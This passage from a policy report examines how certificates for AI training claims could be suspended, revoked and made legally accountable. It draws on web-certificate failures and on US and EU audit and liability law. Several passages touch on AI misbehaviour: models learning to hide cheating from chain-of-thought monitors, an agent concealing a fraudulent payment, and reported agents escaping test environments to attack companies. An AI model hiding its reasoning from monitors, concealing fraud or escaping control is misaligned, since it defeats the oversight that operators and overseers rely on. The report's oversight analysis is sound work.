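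Browser makers can avoid the query by sending users their own lists of revoked certificates. Mozilla's list, OneCRL, includes revoked intermediate certificates, which CAs use to sign their customers' certificates. Firefox treats everything signed with one of these as revoked too.

Public certificate logs help people find certificates that should not have been issued. The forum's rules require CAs to log the certificates they issue, according to the vendor Encryption Consulting. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered, then ask the CA to revoke them.

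### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the government. An intruder broke into its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's staff discovered the problem on 19 July, after repairing a routine test that compared its certificates with its office records. They revoked the false certificates they found and hired a security firm. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

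DigiNotar's staff had missed a certificate that covered Google's websites. In August, an attacker used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports 298,140 affected internet addresses, about 95% of them Iranian. On 28 August, a Gmail user reported a warning from Chrome, which ran an extra check on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had issued it.

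Prins (2011) found in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* that the false Google certificate was missing from the company's records. Under the standard of the time, a status server would normally answer "good" about a serial number it didn't recognise, so DigiNotar's server did not flag the false certificate. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed the server to answer "revoked" unless the number was on a list of known certificates. A register of AI certificates should work the same way, so that a forged certificate fails because it isn't listed.

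The investigators found 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that issued certificates, which generally also held the logs. On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that still trusted the company then did the same. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Its customers needed new certificates, though the Dutch tax administration kept some of the old ones in use with extra precautions.

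### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

Symantec was far larger than DigiNotar, having issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates as of January 2015. In January 2017 a public post pointed out several questionable Symantec certificates. Google investigated and said that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. The number of suspect certificates grew from 127 to at least 30,000.

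Google's engineers thought that rejecting all of Symantec's certificates at once would be too disruptive. Millions of people would have seen security warnings on ordinary websites and might have learned to ignore them. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal instead. Chrome would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016 in April 2018, and nearly all the rest in October 2018, 21 months after the first public post.

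Symantec sold its certificate business to another CA, DigiCert, in a deal worth $950 million, according to PortSwigger's *Product-wide ban on Symantec certificates halted after major websites fail to act*. DigiCert offered customers free replacements, but many were slow to take them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use* reports that in July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular websites still had certificates that browsers would soon reject. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* says the share had fallen but was still above 1% when Mozilla postponed the final step of the distrust in Firefox.

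Some website owners objected that Google was punishing them for Symantec's mistakes. Others replied that once a CA has proved untrustworthy, nobody can rely on any certificate it has issued. That reply is convincing if outsiders cannot tell the good certificates from the bad ones, as with DigiNotar. If they can, a browser maker can reject the riskiest certificates first and give other website owners time to switch to another CA.

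### Entrust, 2024

Entrust's certificates mostly had technical faults, and the bigger problem was its slow response. In one case, 26,668 certificates lacked a link to Entrust's policy document. The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke them. By 1 May 2024 it had revoked 14,736, or about 55%, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*. At one point, only 311 of 944 affected customer accounts had finished replacing their certificates, according to Mozilla's *Entrust* incident page.

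Entrust's missing link probably harmed nobody, but a CA that can't replace certificates quickly over a small fault won't be able to do it after a theft of keys either. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes years of similar faults and broken promises to improve.

Wilson, writing for Mozilla, asked Entrust for a report on its plans by 7 June 2024. On 27 June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from a date eventually set at 12 November. Certificates from before that date would keep working until they expired. Chrome would date each certificate by the timestamp that a public log had added to it, so Entrust could not evade the cut-off by backdating new ones.

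Entrust sold the business to the CA Sectigo in January 2025. Sectigo (2025) says it had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system by September.

| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | An intruder issued false certificates | Poorly supervised partners issued certificates | Repeated faults and late revocations |
| Time until browsers acted | Days after the public learned of it | 15 months to the first large rejection, 21 to the last | About four and a half months after Google's announcement |
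| Existing certificates | Most browsers rejected them at once | Chrome rejected them in stages | They worked until they expired |
| The company | Went bankrupt | Sold the business | Sold the business |

### Certificates that expire sooner

Browsers check a certificate's expiry date much more reliably than its revocation status, because the date is in the certificate and checking it needs no connection to the CA. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum validity of website certificates in stages from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five CAs and all four browser makers voted in favour, and five CAs abstained. The first cut took effect on 15 March 2026 (Hicks, *47-Day TLS Certificates*).

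Suppose a certificate is valid for *T* days and someone discovers, at a uniformly random moment in that period, that it is false. If nobody checks its status, it stays usable for *T*/2 more days on average.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum validity | Average time left after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
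| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

A 47-day limit would not have stopped the attack in Iran, since the false Google certificate would have expired around 26 August, only three days before DigiNotar revoked it. But a website that renews every few weeks has to automate the process, so it can also replace a certificate quickly in an emergency. The forum lets CAs skip revocation for the shortest-lived certificates, now those valid for at most 7 days, down from 10.

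A certifier of AI training can't repeat an audit every 47 days, but it could issue a certificate for several years and add a signed status note, valid for two weeks, that the developer downloads automatically. If the certifier suspended the certificate, it would stop issuing notes, and the last one would expire after a week on average. A bank's software could check the note's date and signature without contacting the certifier each time it used the model. The certifier's server would have to be reliable, because a two-week failure would make every certificate look suspended.

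### Claim A, found false after three months

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March with a certificate for claim A, that no automated grader received the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. On 1 June an engineer finds that a program failed to remove the chain of thought from some unfinished attempts, so one grader received it in 0.4% of the episodes in the seventh of ten training runs. A similar error at Anthropic also went unnoticed for a long time.

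A reasonable schedule might look like this, counting from the engineer's discovery:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | The developer tells the certifier and preserves the logs |
| Day 2 | The certifier suspends the certificate, marks it as suspended in the public register and alerts subscribers |
| Days 2 to 12 | The certifier reads the grader's inputs and searches the developer's other runs and models for the same error |
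| Day 12 | Reviewers who did not work on the original audit decide to revoke; the certificate stays suspended while the developer can appeal |
| Day 33 | If the developer has not appealed, the certifier makes the revocation final and the developer removes the mark |

Certifiers often allow six months for correction, but that would be pointless here. A company with a poor complaints procedure can write a better one, but the developer can't change what the grader received in a past training run. A suspension only gives the certifier time to find out whether the report is true.

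The register should also show when the claim was false. If a company's management system gets worse in June, its certificate may still have been accurate in March. Claim A, however, was false on the day of release, so a bank that approved the model in April needs to revisit that decision. The register should identify the affected version by its hash and give the reason, the runs involved and the share of episodes exposed. The reason matters because an honest error that the developer reported within a day has different implications for the bank than a grader that the developer concealed.

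A start-up may have fine-tuned the model's weights and used them as the starting point for its own certificate. If the parent model fails claim A, so does every model that inherits its weights, and the certifier should suspend all of their certificates together. Firefox's treatment of intermediate certificates is a good precedent. Under the draft criteria, the same rule applies to models trained on examples of the parent's reasoning. The certifier can suspend these certificates together only if each one lists the hashes of the earlier models it depends on.

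To regain a certificate for claim A, the developer would have to go back to the checkpoint saved before the seventh run and repeat the last four runs without the error. At $5 million per run, that would cost $20 million. If the error had been in the first run, the developer would have to repeat all ten, though not the pretraining. The new model would also need its own hazard test for claim B.

Further training of the flawed model would not be enough. If the model learned from the grader to leave cheating out of its reasoning, engineers could try to reverse this with examples in which a model's reasoning mentions cheating. But someone would have to choose those examples by reading the reasoning, and the draft criteria forbid that too. The model's reasoning might also come to mention only the kinds of cheating in the examples. The developer could instead accept a narrower certificate that discloses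 the exposure.

Claim B can be much easier to correct. If the developer tested the wrong checkpoint, it can rerun the test on the released one, perhaps within days. The certifier would still revoke the old certificate, because the developer had not tested the released weights when it made the claim.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that runs its model as an online service can replace the weights on its own servers, but not the copies that people have downloaded. If 40,000 people have copies, some will have renamed the files, fine-tuned them or put them on machines that never connect to the internet. The files will still work after the certificate is suspended or revoked, and copies of the download page may still show the certification mark.

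Website certificates have less of this problem because browsers enforce the decision for their users. Someone who visits a site with a rejected certificate sees a full-page warning. Programs that load AI models could do something similar by hashing the weights, looking up the hash in the register and warning the operator. This would help a bank that wants to follow the rules, but an unwilling operator could turn the check off. A fine-tuned copy would also have a new hash that the register might not list.

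Whether a customer should stop using a model after its certificate is revoked depends on how they use it. A bank that used it to summarise letters might carry on. A company that let it write software unsupervised would have more reason to worry, because it may have relied on the model's chain of thought to reveal misconduct. The company could take away some of the model's tools or have people review its work until a replacement was ready.

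### Certifiers that would rather not revoke

A certifier that revokes a large client's certificate risks losing the client's fees and admits that its own audit may have missed something. Pressure not to revoke can also come from the client's customers. In 2024, several major customers of DigiCert said they could not replace their certificates within 24 hours. On Mozilla's *DigiCert* incident page, the team that manages Chrome's list of certificate authorities replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions, but that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks of revoking on time. This in effect left DigiCert to decide whether to break the 24-hour rule.

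One remedy is to agree in the contract how revocation will be handled. Website customers already have to accept that a certificate authority may revoke a certificate immediately if the rules require it, but many can't or won't act in time, according to the forum post *issuance to subscribers who cannot tolerate prompt revocation*. An AI certifier could require clients to name a replacement model in advance, or to practise a suspension once a year.

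Fixed deadlines help because outsiders can see when a certifier misses one. The certifier should have to publish the dates it received the evidence, suspended the certificate and made its decision. Still, certificate authorities knew about the five-day deadline and often missed it. Entrust lost its trusted status because browser makers were willing to remove it. AI certification has no equivalent enforcer yet, though a scheme owner could have the power to suspend a certificate when the certifier fails to act. Websites that host models could also refuse to display marks from certifiers that repeatedly miss deadlines.

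Removing an AI certifier would be difficult if there were only three or four. Symantec got 21 months because of its size, and an AI certifier with a third of the market might get a similar delay. To make removal practical, the scheme owner could require certifiers to keep their evidence in a form that another certifier can take over and recheck.

### Revoking by mistake

A mistaken revocation can do serious harm. The developer may lose contracts, and customers may rush to replace a sound model with a worse one. A competitor could also try to provoke a mistaken revocation by sending the certifier forged logs shortly before a product launch.

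A simple calculation shows why a certifier should need less evidence to suspend than to revoke. Suppose that leaving a false certificate in force would cost relying parties $10 million, and that a short suspension would cost an innocent developer $2 million. If *p* is the probability that the claim is false, suspension has the lower expected cost when:

> 10p > 2(1 − p), so p > 1/6, or about 17%

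If wrongly revoking the certificate would cost the developer $20 million, the certifier should revoke only when 10*p* > 20(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed two-thirds. The dollar figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but revocation will nearly always cost an innocent developer more than a brief suspension.

If a certificate can be suspended on little evidence, the suspension needs a short time limit. Otherwise, a competitor could use a forged complaint to do nearly as much damage as a revocation would. Two weeks might be enough to check a specific allegation about one grader. If the developer deposited hashes of its logs during training, the certifier could tell within minutes whether a leaked log matched the original, although a mismatch wouldn't prove that the developer had done nothing wrong.

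While a developer appeals, the register could show that the certificate is suspended and under appeal, along with the developer's reply. IOAS keeps its sanctions secret during an appeal. Doing the same here would help a developer facing a false allegation, but it would be a poor rule for claim A, because customers might give the model more freedom in the meantime. If the certifier turns out to be wrong, it should restore the certificate and send a correction to everyone who received the original alert.

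## What the law requires and what an attestation is worth in court

A developer can still sell a frontier model in California without letting any outsider check how it trained or tested the model. Lawmakers there have written independent audits into several AI bills, but by July 2026 no such requirement had become law, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required audits from 2030, but the committee reports that the bill's author removed that requirement to meet objections. Trade groups had complained that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards, so California regulated the auditors first.

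### SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires anyone to undergo an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

SB 813 creates a title, "independent verification organization" (IVO), which the state's Government Operations Agency awards to AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Fairly Trained's annual fee would probably break that rule because only successful applicants pay it.

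The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

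Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The report doesn't have to include the IVO's findings about any developer.

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was done under a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the law firm summary on Mondaq, the meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause may change little, since a court could normally consider a relevant audit anyway. It refers to the fact that an audit was done, whatever its result, so an injured person might use the same report to show that the developer knew about a fault and ignored it.

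From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the agency. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. If a large frontier developer put claim A in its safety framework, an audit of the controls that keep reasoning away from graders would probably count, because SB 53 requires such developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Without that commitment, the audit might fall outside the definition, because California has no law against showing a model's chain of thought to a grader.

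The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these independence rules:

- The auditor may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a control system that it designed for the developer.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on the audit.
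- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them join immediately. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues wanted waiting periods for moves in either direction between auditor and developer. The business relationship rule could affect Accenture, which shares a business group with Anthropic, if its work as an embedded evaluator counts as a covered audit.

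The audit report must include the scope, results, supporting evidence, any gaps in the auditor's access and, where appropriate, suggested remedies for each deficiency. The auditor signs and dates a statement that it followed the law, and keeps the documents for ten years. It gives the report to the developer, but the law does not require publication, so a bank that wants to know whether the auditor saw every training run has to ask the developer for a copy.

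If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry or refer it to the state's attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency gives it written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them.

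### The liability protection that SB 813 lost

The first version of SB 813 would have given developers a much stronger reason to seek certification. It would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit when someone sues the developer |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
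| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, until it finds admissible evidence to the contrary |
| September 2026 (final) | The audit is relevant but not conclusive |

In 2025, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented legal protection as the benefit developers would get for meeting voluntary standards. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* supported the idea because it offered companies a predictable framework without heavy regulation, but cautioned lawmakers about who would do the certifying. The argument for legal protection has some force because a certificate for claim A could require a developer to give outsiders access to years of logs, and few companies will agree to that without getting something in return.

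The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) argued against immunity because companies take more care when they may have to pay for the harm they cause, and because immunity leaves the injured person to bear the loss. The committee also doubted that the certifiers would be independent, since the draft set no threshold for independence from the AI industry and would have had certifiers audit their own independence. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought that only a handful of organisations would qualify. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and a group representing plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill.

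A complete defence would also be worth most to the riskiest developers. Suppose losing a lawsuit would cost a developer $50 million. The defence would be worth $5 million to a careful developer with a 10% chance of losing and $40 million to a careless one with an 80% chance, so the careless developer would pay far more for a lenient certifier. TRUSTe's seal seems to have attracted less trustworthy websites even though it offered no legal protection.

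The presumption in the May draft, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), was much weaker than it may sound, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and the same evidence could overcome the presumption.

The early drafts would also have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a model it certified caused significant harm, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Revoking a designation after any serious accident would be too blunt, since a model can fully satisfy claim A and still help someone commit fraud. Removing the ground about obsolete methods seems a mistake, because a certifier that searches only for copied text, for example, would become useless for claim A if models began to reason in numbers.

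By January 2026, SB 813 included a state commission that would designate IVOs. The IVOs would certify AI systems and could revoke a certificate at any time, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The final law has no commission and gives IVOs no express power to certify. An IVO could still issue a certificate for claim A under a private scheme, but the law has no rules for keeping that certificate current or withdrawing it.

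### Earlier deadlines

On 18 September 2026, Newsom brought some of the dates forward. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says he was responding to public alarm over incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked other companies. The dates below come from the two laws and the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*.

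| Task | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The order's wording supports only 1 December 2027 as the date for the registry, although the summary on Mondaq also gives 1 May 2027. For the 13 months after 1 December, a relying party will be able to look up registered auditors, but unregistered ones can still work legally. Neither the law nor the order sets a date for designating the first IVO.

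SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its clause about lawsuits covers only audits that follow a standard the agency has identified, so it can have little effect until the agency identifies some.

### The November 2026 proposals

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws. The state published them on 18 November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report prepared with four outside experts. Under its proposals, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

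This would matter a great deal for claim A, because verifiers could examine the logs of what the graders received before anyone deleted them. The state would still have to include how reasoning is handled in its standards.

The report also recommends that California license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or competence, according to CalMatters. The state would consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting AI companies hire them. The Gujarat experiment supports that idea, but only as part of a package of changes. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

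One recommendation could work against the others. The state would put a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors and use it to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $100,000 to the cost of a $1 million audit. A company required to have an audit could then save money by choosing a smaller one, unless the state set the audit's scope.

These proposals would become law only if the legislature enacted them. Its members can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models, but he does not mention auditors in the statement that CalMatters quotes.

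### Illinois, New York and Washington

Illinois has gone further than California. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the job. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists what the report must contain, including:

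- whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law
- any material deviations, with an explanation
- an assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the methods and the kinds of information that the auditor used
- the people involved, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
- the lead auditor's signature

In Illinois, state authorities can read the full report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary. Relying parties there will therefore learn more than those in California, where a registered auditor reports only to its client. But an Illinois audit would be weak evidence for claim A, even if the developer's framework included that claim. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer had substantially complied despite a handful of exposed episodes, which would make claim A false. Much of the audit also relies on criteria that the developer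 writes for itself, which is a common weakness.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports, and it has no equivalent of Illinois's annual audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as the inspiration for the New York and Illinois laws. It defends this approach as a way for governments to gather evidence about AI risks before settling on stricter rules. That evidence is reliable only if somebody checks what the companies disclose. In Virginia, HB 797 orders a study on licensing AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

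Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to use one twice a year. The centre would receive the audit results and could discipline IVOs or refer developers to the attorney general. A client would find it harder to silence an IVO that had to send its findings to the government than to silence a registered auditor in California.

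The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that falsely tells customers it follows the accord could still face a claim for deceptive advertising, but such a claim would be hard to prove because the accord doesn't define a qualified assessor.

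| Law or proposal | Outside check on frontier developers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None required; rules for the auditors | Signed |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Throughout training, development and deployment | Recommendations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Takes effect in January 2027 |
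| Great American AI Act | Licensed IVO, twice a year | Discussion draft |
| White House accord | External auditor | Voluntary |

### Certificates under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for issuing and withdrawing certificates, but they apply only to the relatively few AI systems classed as "high-risk", such as those that sort job applicants, identify people by their faces or control medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things.

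Sometimes a notified body has to do the assessment. A notified body is a certifier that an EU country has approved and reported to the European Commission. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors. Under the Act's own procedure, it examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documents. It can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

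Providers assess their own systems for most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. In ISO/IEC terminology, this is a first-party declaration. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need assessment by a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant European standards. Medical devices and other products with their own safety laws follow the procedures in those laws.

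Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate can last at most four years for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew it after a new assessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider must be able to appeal.

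Four years is a long time for an AI model, but it is only an upper limit. The Act requires a new assessment if the provider substantially modifies the system before then. It makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider described the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them.

The Act also lets a notified body's sound certificates stay valid for nine months after it loses its designation, provided that a national authority confirms the certified system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it. Browser makers had to improvise a similar transition when they stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

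None of this is fully in use yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 delayed the start of the duties for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A notified body would not normally certify claim A or claim B, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. Developers of the most capable of these models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

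The code requires its signatories to bring in qualified, independent external evaluators for these models. A signatory is exempt if it can show that the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The evaluators test the model and report what they find, but they don't issue certificates. Their report could be evidence for claim B if someone also checked that they had tested the released weights.

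### When a certifier's statement is false

If a certifier gets claim A or claim B wrong and someone who trusted the certificate suffers a loss, the usual starting point for the legal analysis is *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California case about shoes.

Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. The shoes had the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine that told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good ones. Hanberry alleged that the soles were dangerously slippery and that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly. The trial court dismissed her claims against Hearst, but the appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. The appeal court did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

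The court reasoned that Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit, to encourage people to buy them, and had claimed to know more than its readers did. Hearst had not made or sold the shoes, but its seal could persuade someone to buy them.

The court rejected Hanberry's other claims, for breach of warranty and strict liability, which could have made Hearst liable even if it had been careful. The court said the seal implied at most that Hearst had tested samples and found the design and materials satisfactory. If a single pair of shoes left the factory with a defect, the court reasoned, its maker and sellers should be liable.

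A certifier's liability therefore depends heavily on what it said. A certificate for claim A might state that the certifier examined the records of every reinforcement learning run. If it examined only half, that statement would be false, and the certifier would have had no reasonable grounds for making it. If it examined all the records competently but missed one exposure in a million, a claim based on *Hanberry* would be much weaker. A certificate stating that "no grader saw the chain of thought" would be riskier, because the certifier would be promising a result and not only a search.

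Hanberry did not change the law for people who lose only money, and a later California case is less favourable to them. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992), investors had bought into the computer company Osborne after reading accounts that Arthur Young had audited, and Osborne then went bankrupt. The state's supreme court held that an auditor generally owes its duty of care to its client. Outsiders can sue for negligent misrepresentation only if the auditor intended its report to influence them in a particular kind of transaction.

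A bank that loses money because it trusted a certificate for claim A would need to meet that test. The bank could argue that the whole purpose of a public mark is to influence customers. The certifier could reply that it did not know who would use the model or for what. Before it buys, a bank can improve its position by asking the certifier to address the report to the bank and name the intended use.

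The bank would also have to prove that the false statement caused its loss. This could be very difficult for claim A. If an AI agent concealed a fraudulent payment, the bank would have to connect the concealment to a grader that had read 0.4% of the chains of thought in one run. Causation may be easier to prove for claim B. If the certifier approved a test of the wrong checkpoint, the bank can test the right one and see whether the score would have changed its decision.

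### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The biggest test of a European certifier's liability concerned breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP implants before French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system and examined its design documents.

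Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She pointed out that the company had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and had never inspected its business records or ordered tests of the implants. She argued that checking the invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

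The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that a notified body had no general duty under the medical device rules of the time to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court agreed that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to each country's law.

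National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, though in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In France, a large group of women sued TÜV Rheinland, and the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent in 2021. Women with the same implants could therefore have had very different chances of compensation depending on where they sued.

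An auditor of claim A could face the same question about warning signs. Schmitt's proposed check, comparing PIP's purchases with its products, resembles comparing a developer's computing use with its training logs. An auditor who has seen 1,000 unexplained hours on a cluster can't easily say later that nothing looked wrong, and should record the developer's explanation and the steps taken to check it. Perversely, an auditor who never asked for the usage records might have a better defence under the reasoning in C-219/15. The scheme owner can prevent this by making the comparison compulsory in the criteria.

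In 2017, the EU adopted new rules for medical devices that require unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act's procedure calls for periodic audits, but not unannounced ones. The Act also requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless their national government accepts the liability or does the assessment itself.

### How much liability is useful

Liability gives a certifier a financial reason to be strict, which can offset its fear of losing a client. Suppose it charges $300,000 for an audit, and has a 1% chance of making an error that costs relying parties $20 million. Another $50,000 of checking would halve that chance. If the certifier is liable for the whole loss, the extra checking saves it $100,000 on average:

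> (1% − 0.5%) × $20 million = $100,000

The attesting firm therefore does the checking. If its liability is capped at its fee, the extra work costs $50,000 and saves it only $1,500, so it skips the checking.

A single $20 million judgment could bankrupt a small certifier, and only a few organisations can examine a frontier training run. Insurers have little history from which to price the risk. Certifiers facing unlimited liability might leave the business or make statements too narrow for anyone to rely on. A reasonable compromise is to cap liability for honest mistakes at several times the fee, require insurance up to the cap, and have no cap for recklessness or fraud. A contract between the certifier and the developer can set such a cap, but it may not bind injured third parties, so a legislature would have to extend the cap to them.

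### When a developer misuses an accurate certificate

An accurate certificate can still mislead people if the developer exaggerates what it certifies. For example, a developer with a valid certificate for one specific claim might advertise its model as "independently certified safe". The certifier made no such statement, so the main legal claim would be against the developer for false advertising.

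| Rule | What it covers | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Deceptive statements to customers | The Federal Trade Commission |
| Lanham Act, section 43(a) | False statements in advertising about goods or services | Businesses that lose sales or reputation |
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Misrepresenting the certification of goods or services sold for personal use | Consumers |
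| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk | The state's attorney general |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Showing consumers a quality mark without authorisation, or claiming an approval without meeting its terms | National authorities and, under national law, consumers |

The EU directive is particularly useful against a developer that keeps displaying a mark after revocation. It bans the unauthorised display of a quality mark in all circumstances, so an authority need not prove that the mark changed anyone's decision to buy. A rival suing under section 43(a) must show that the statement was likely to influence customers and that the rival itself was harmed. Such a case can be hard, as the maker of electrical switches found when it sued over a competitor's use of the UL mark.

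SB 53 may apply to claim A, because a developer that monitors the chain of thought for signs of dangerous conduct is managing a catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It might therefore excuse claim A on the day of release, if nobody had yet discovered the engineer's bug. The developer would find it much harder to defend repeating claim A on the product page after the certifier had told it about the exposed episodes.
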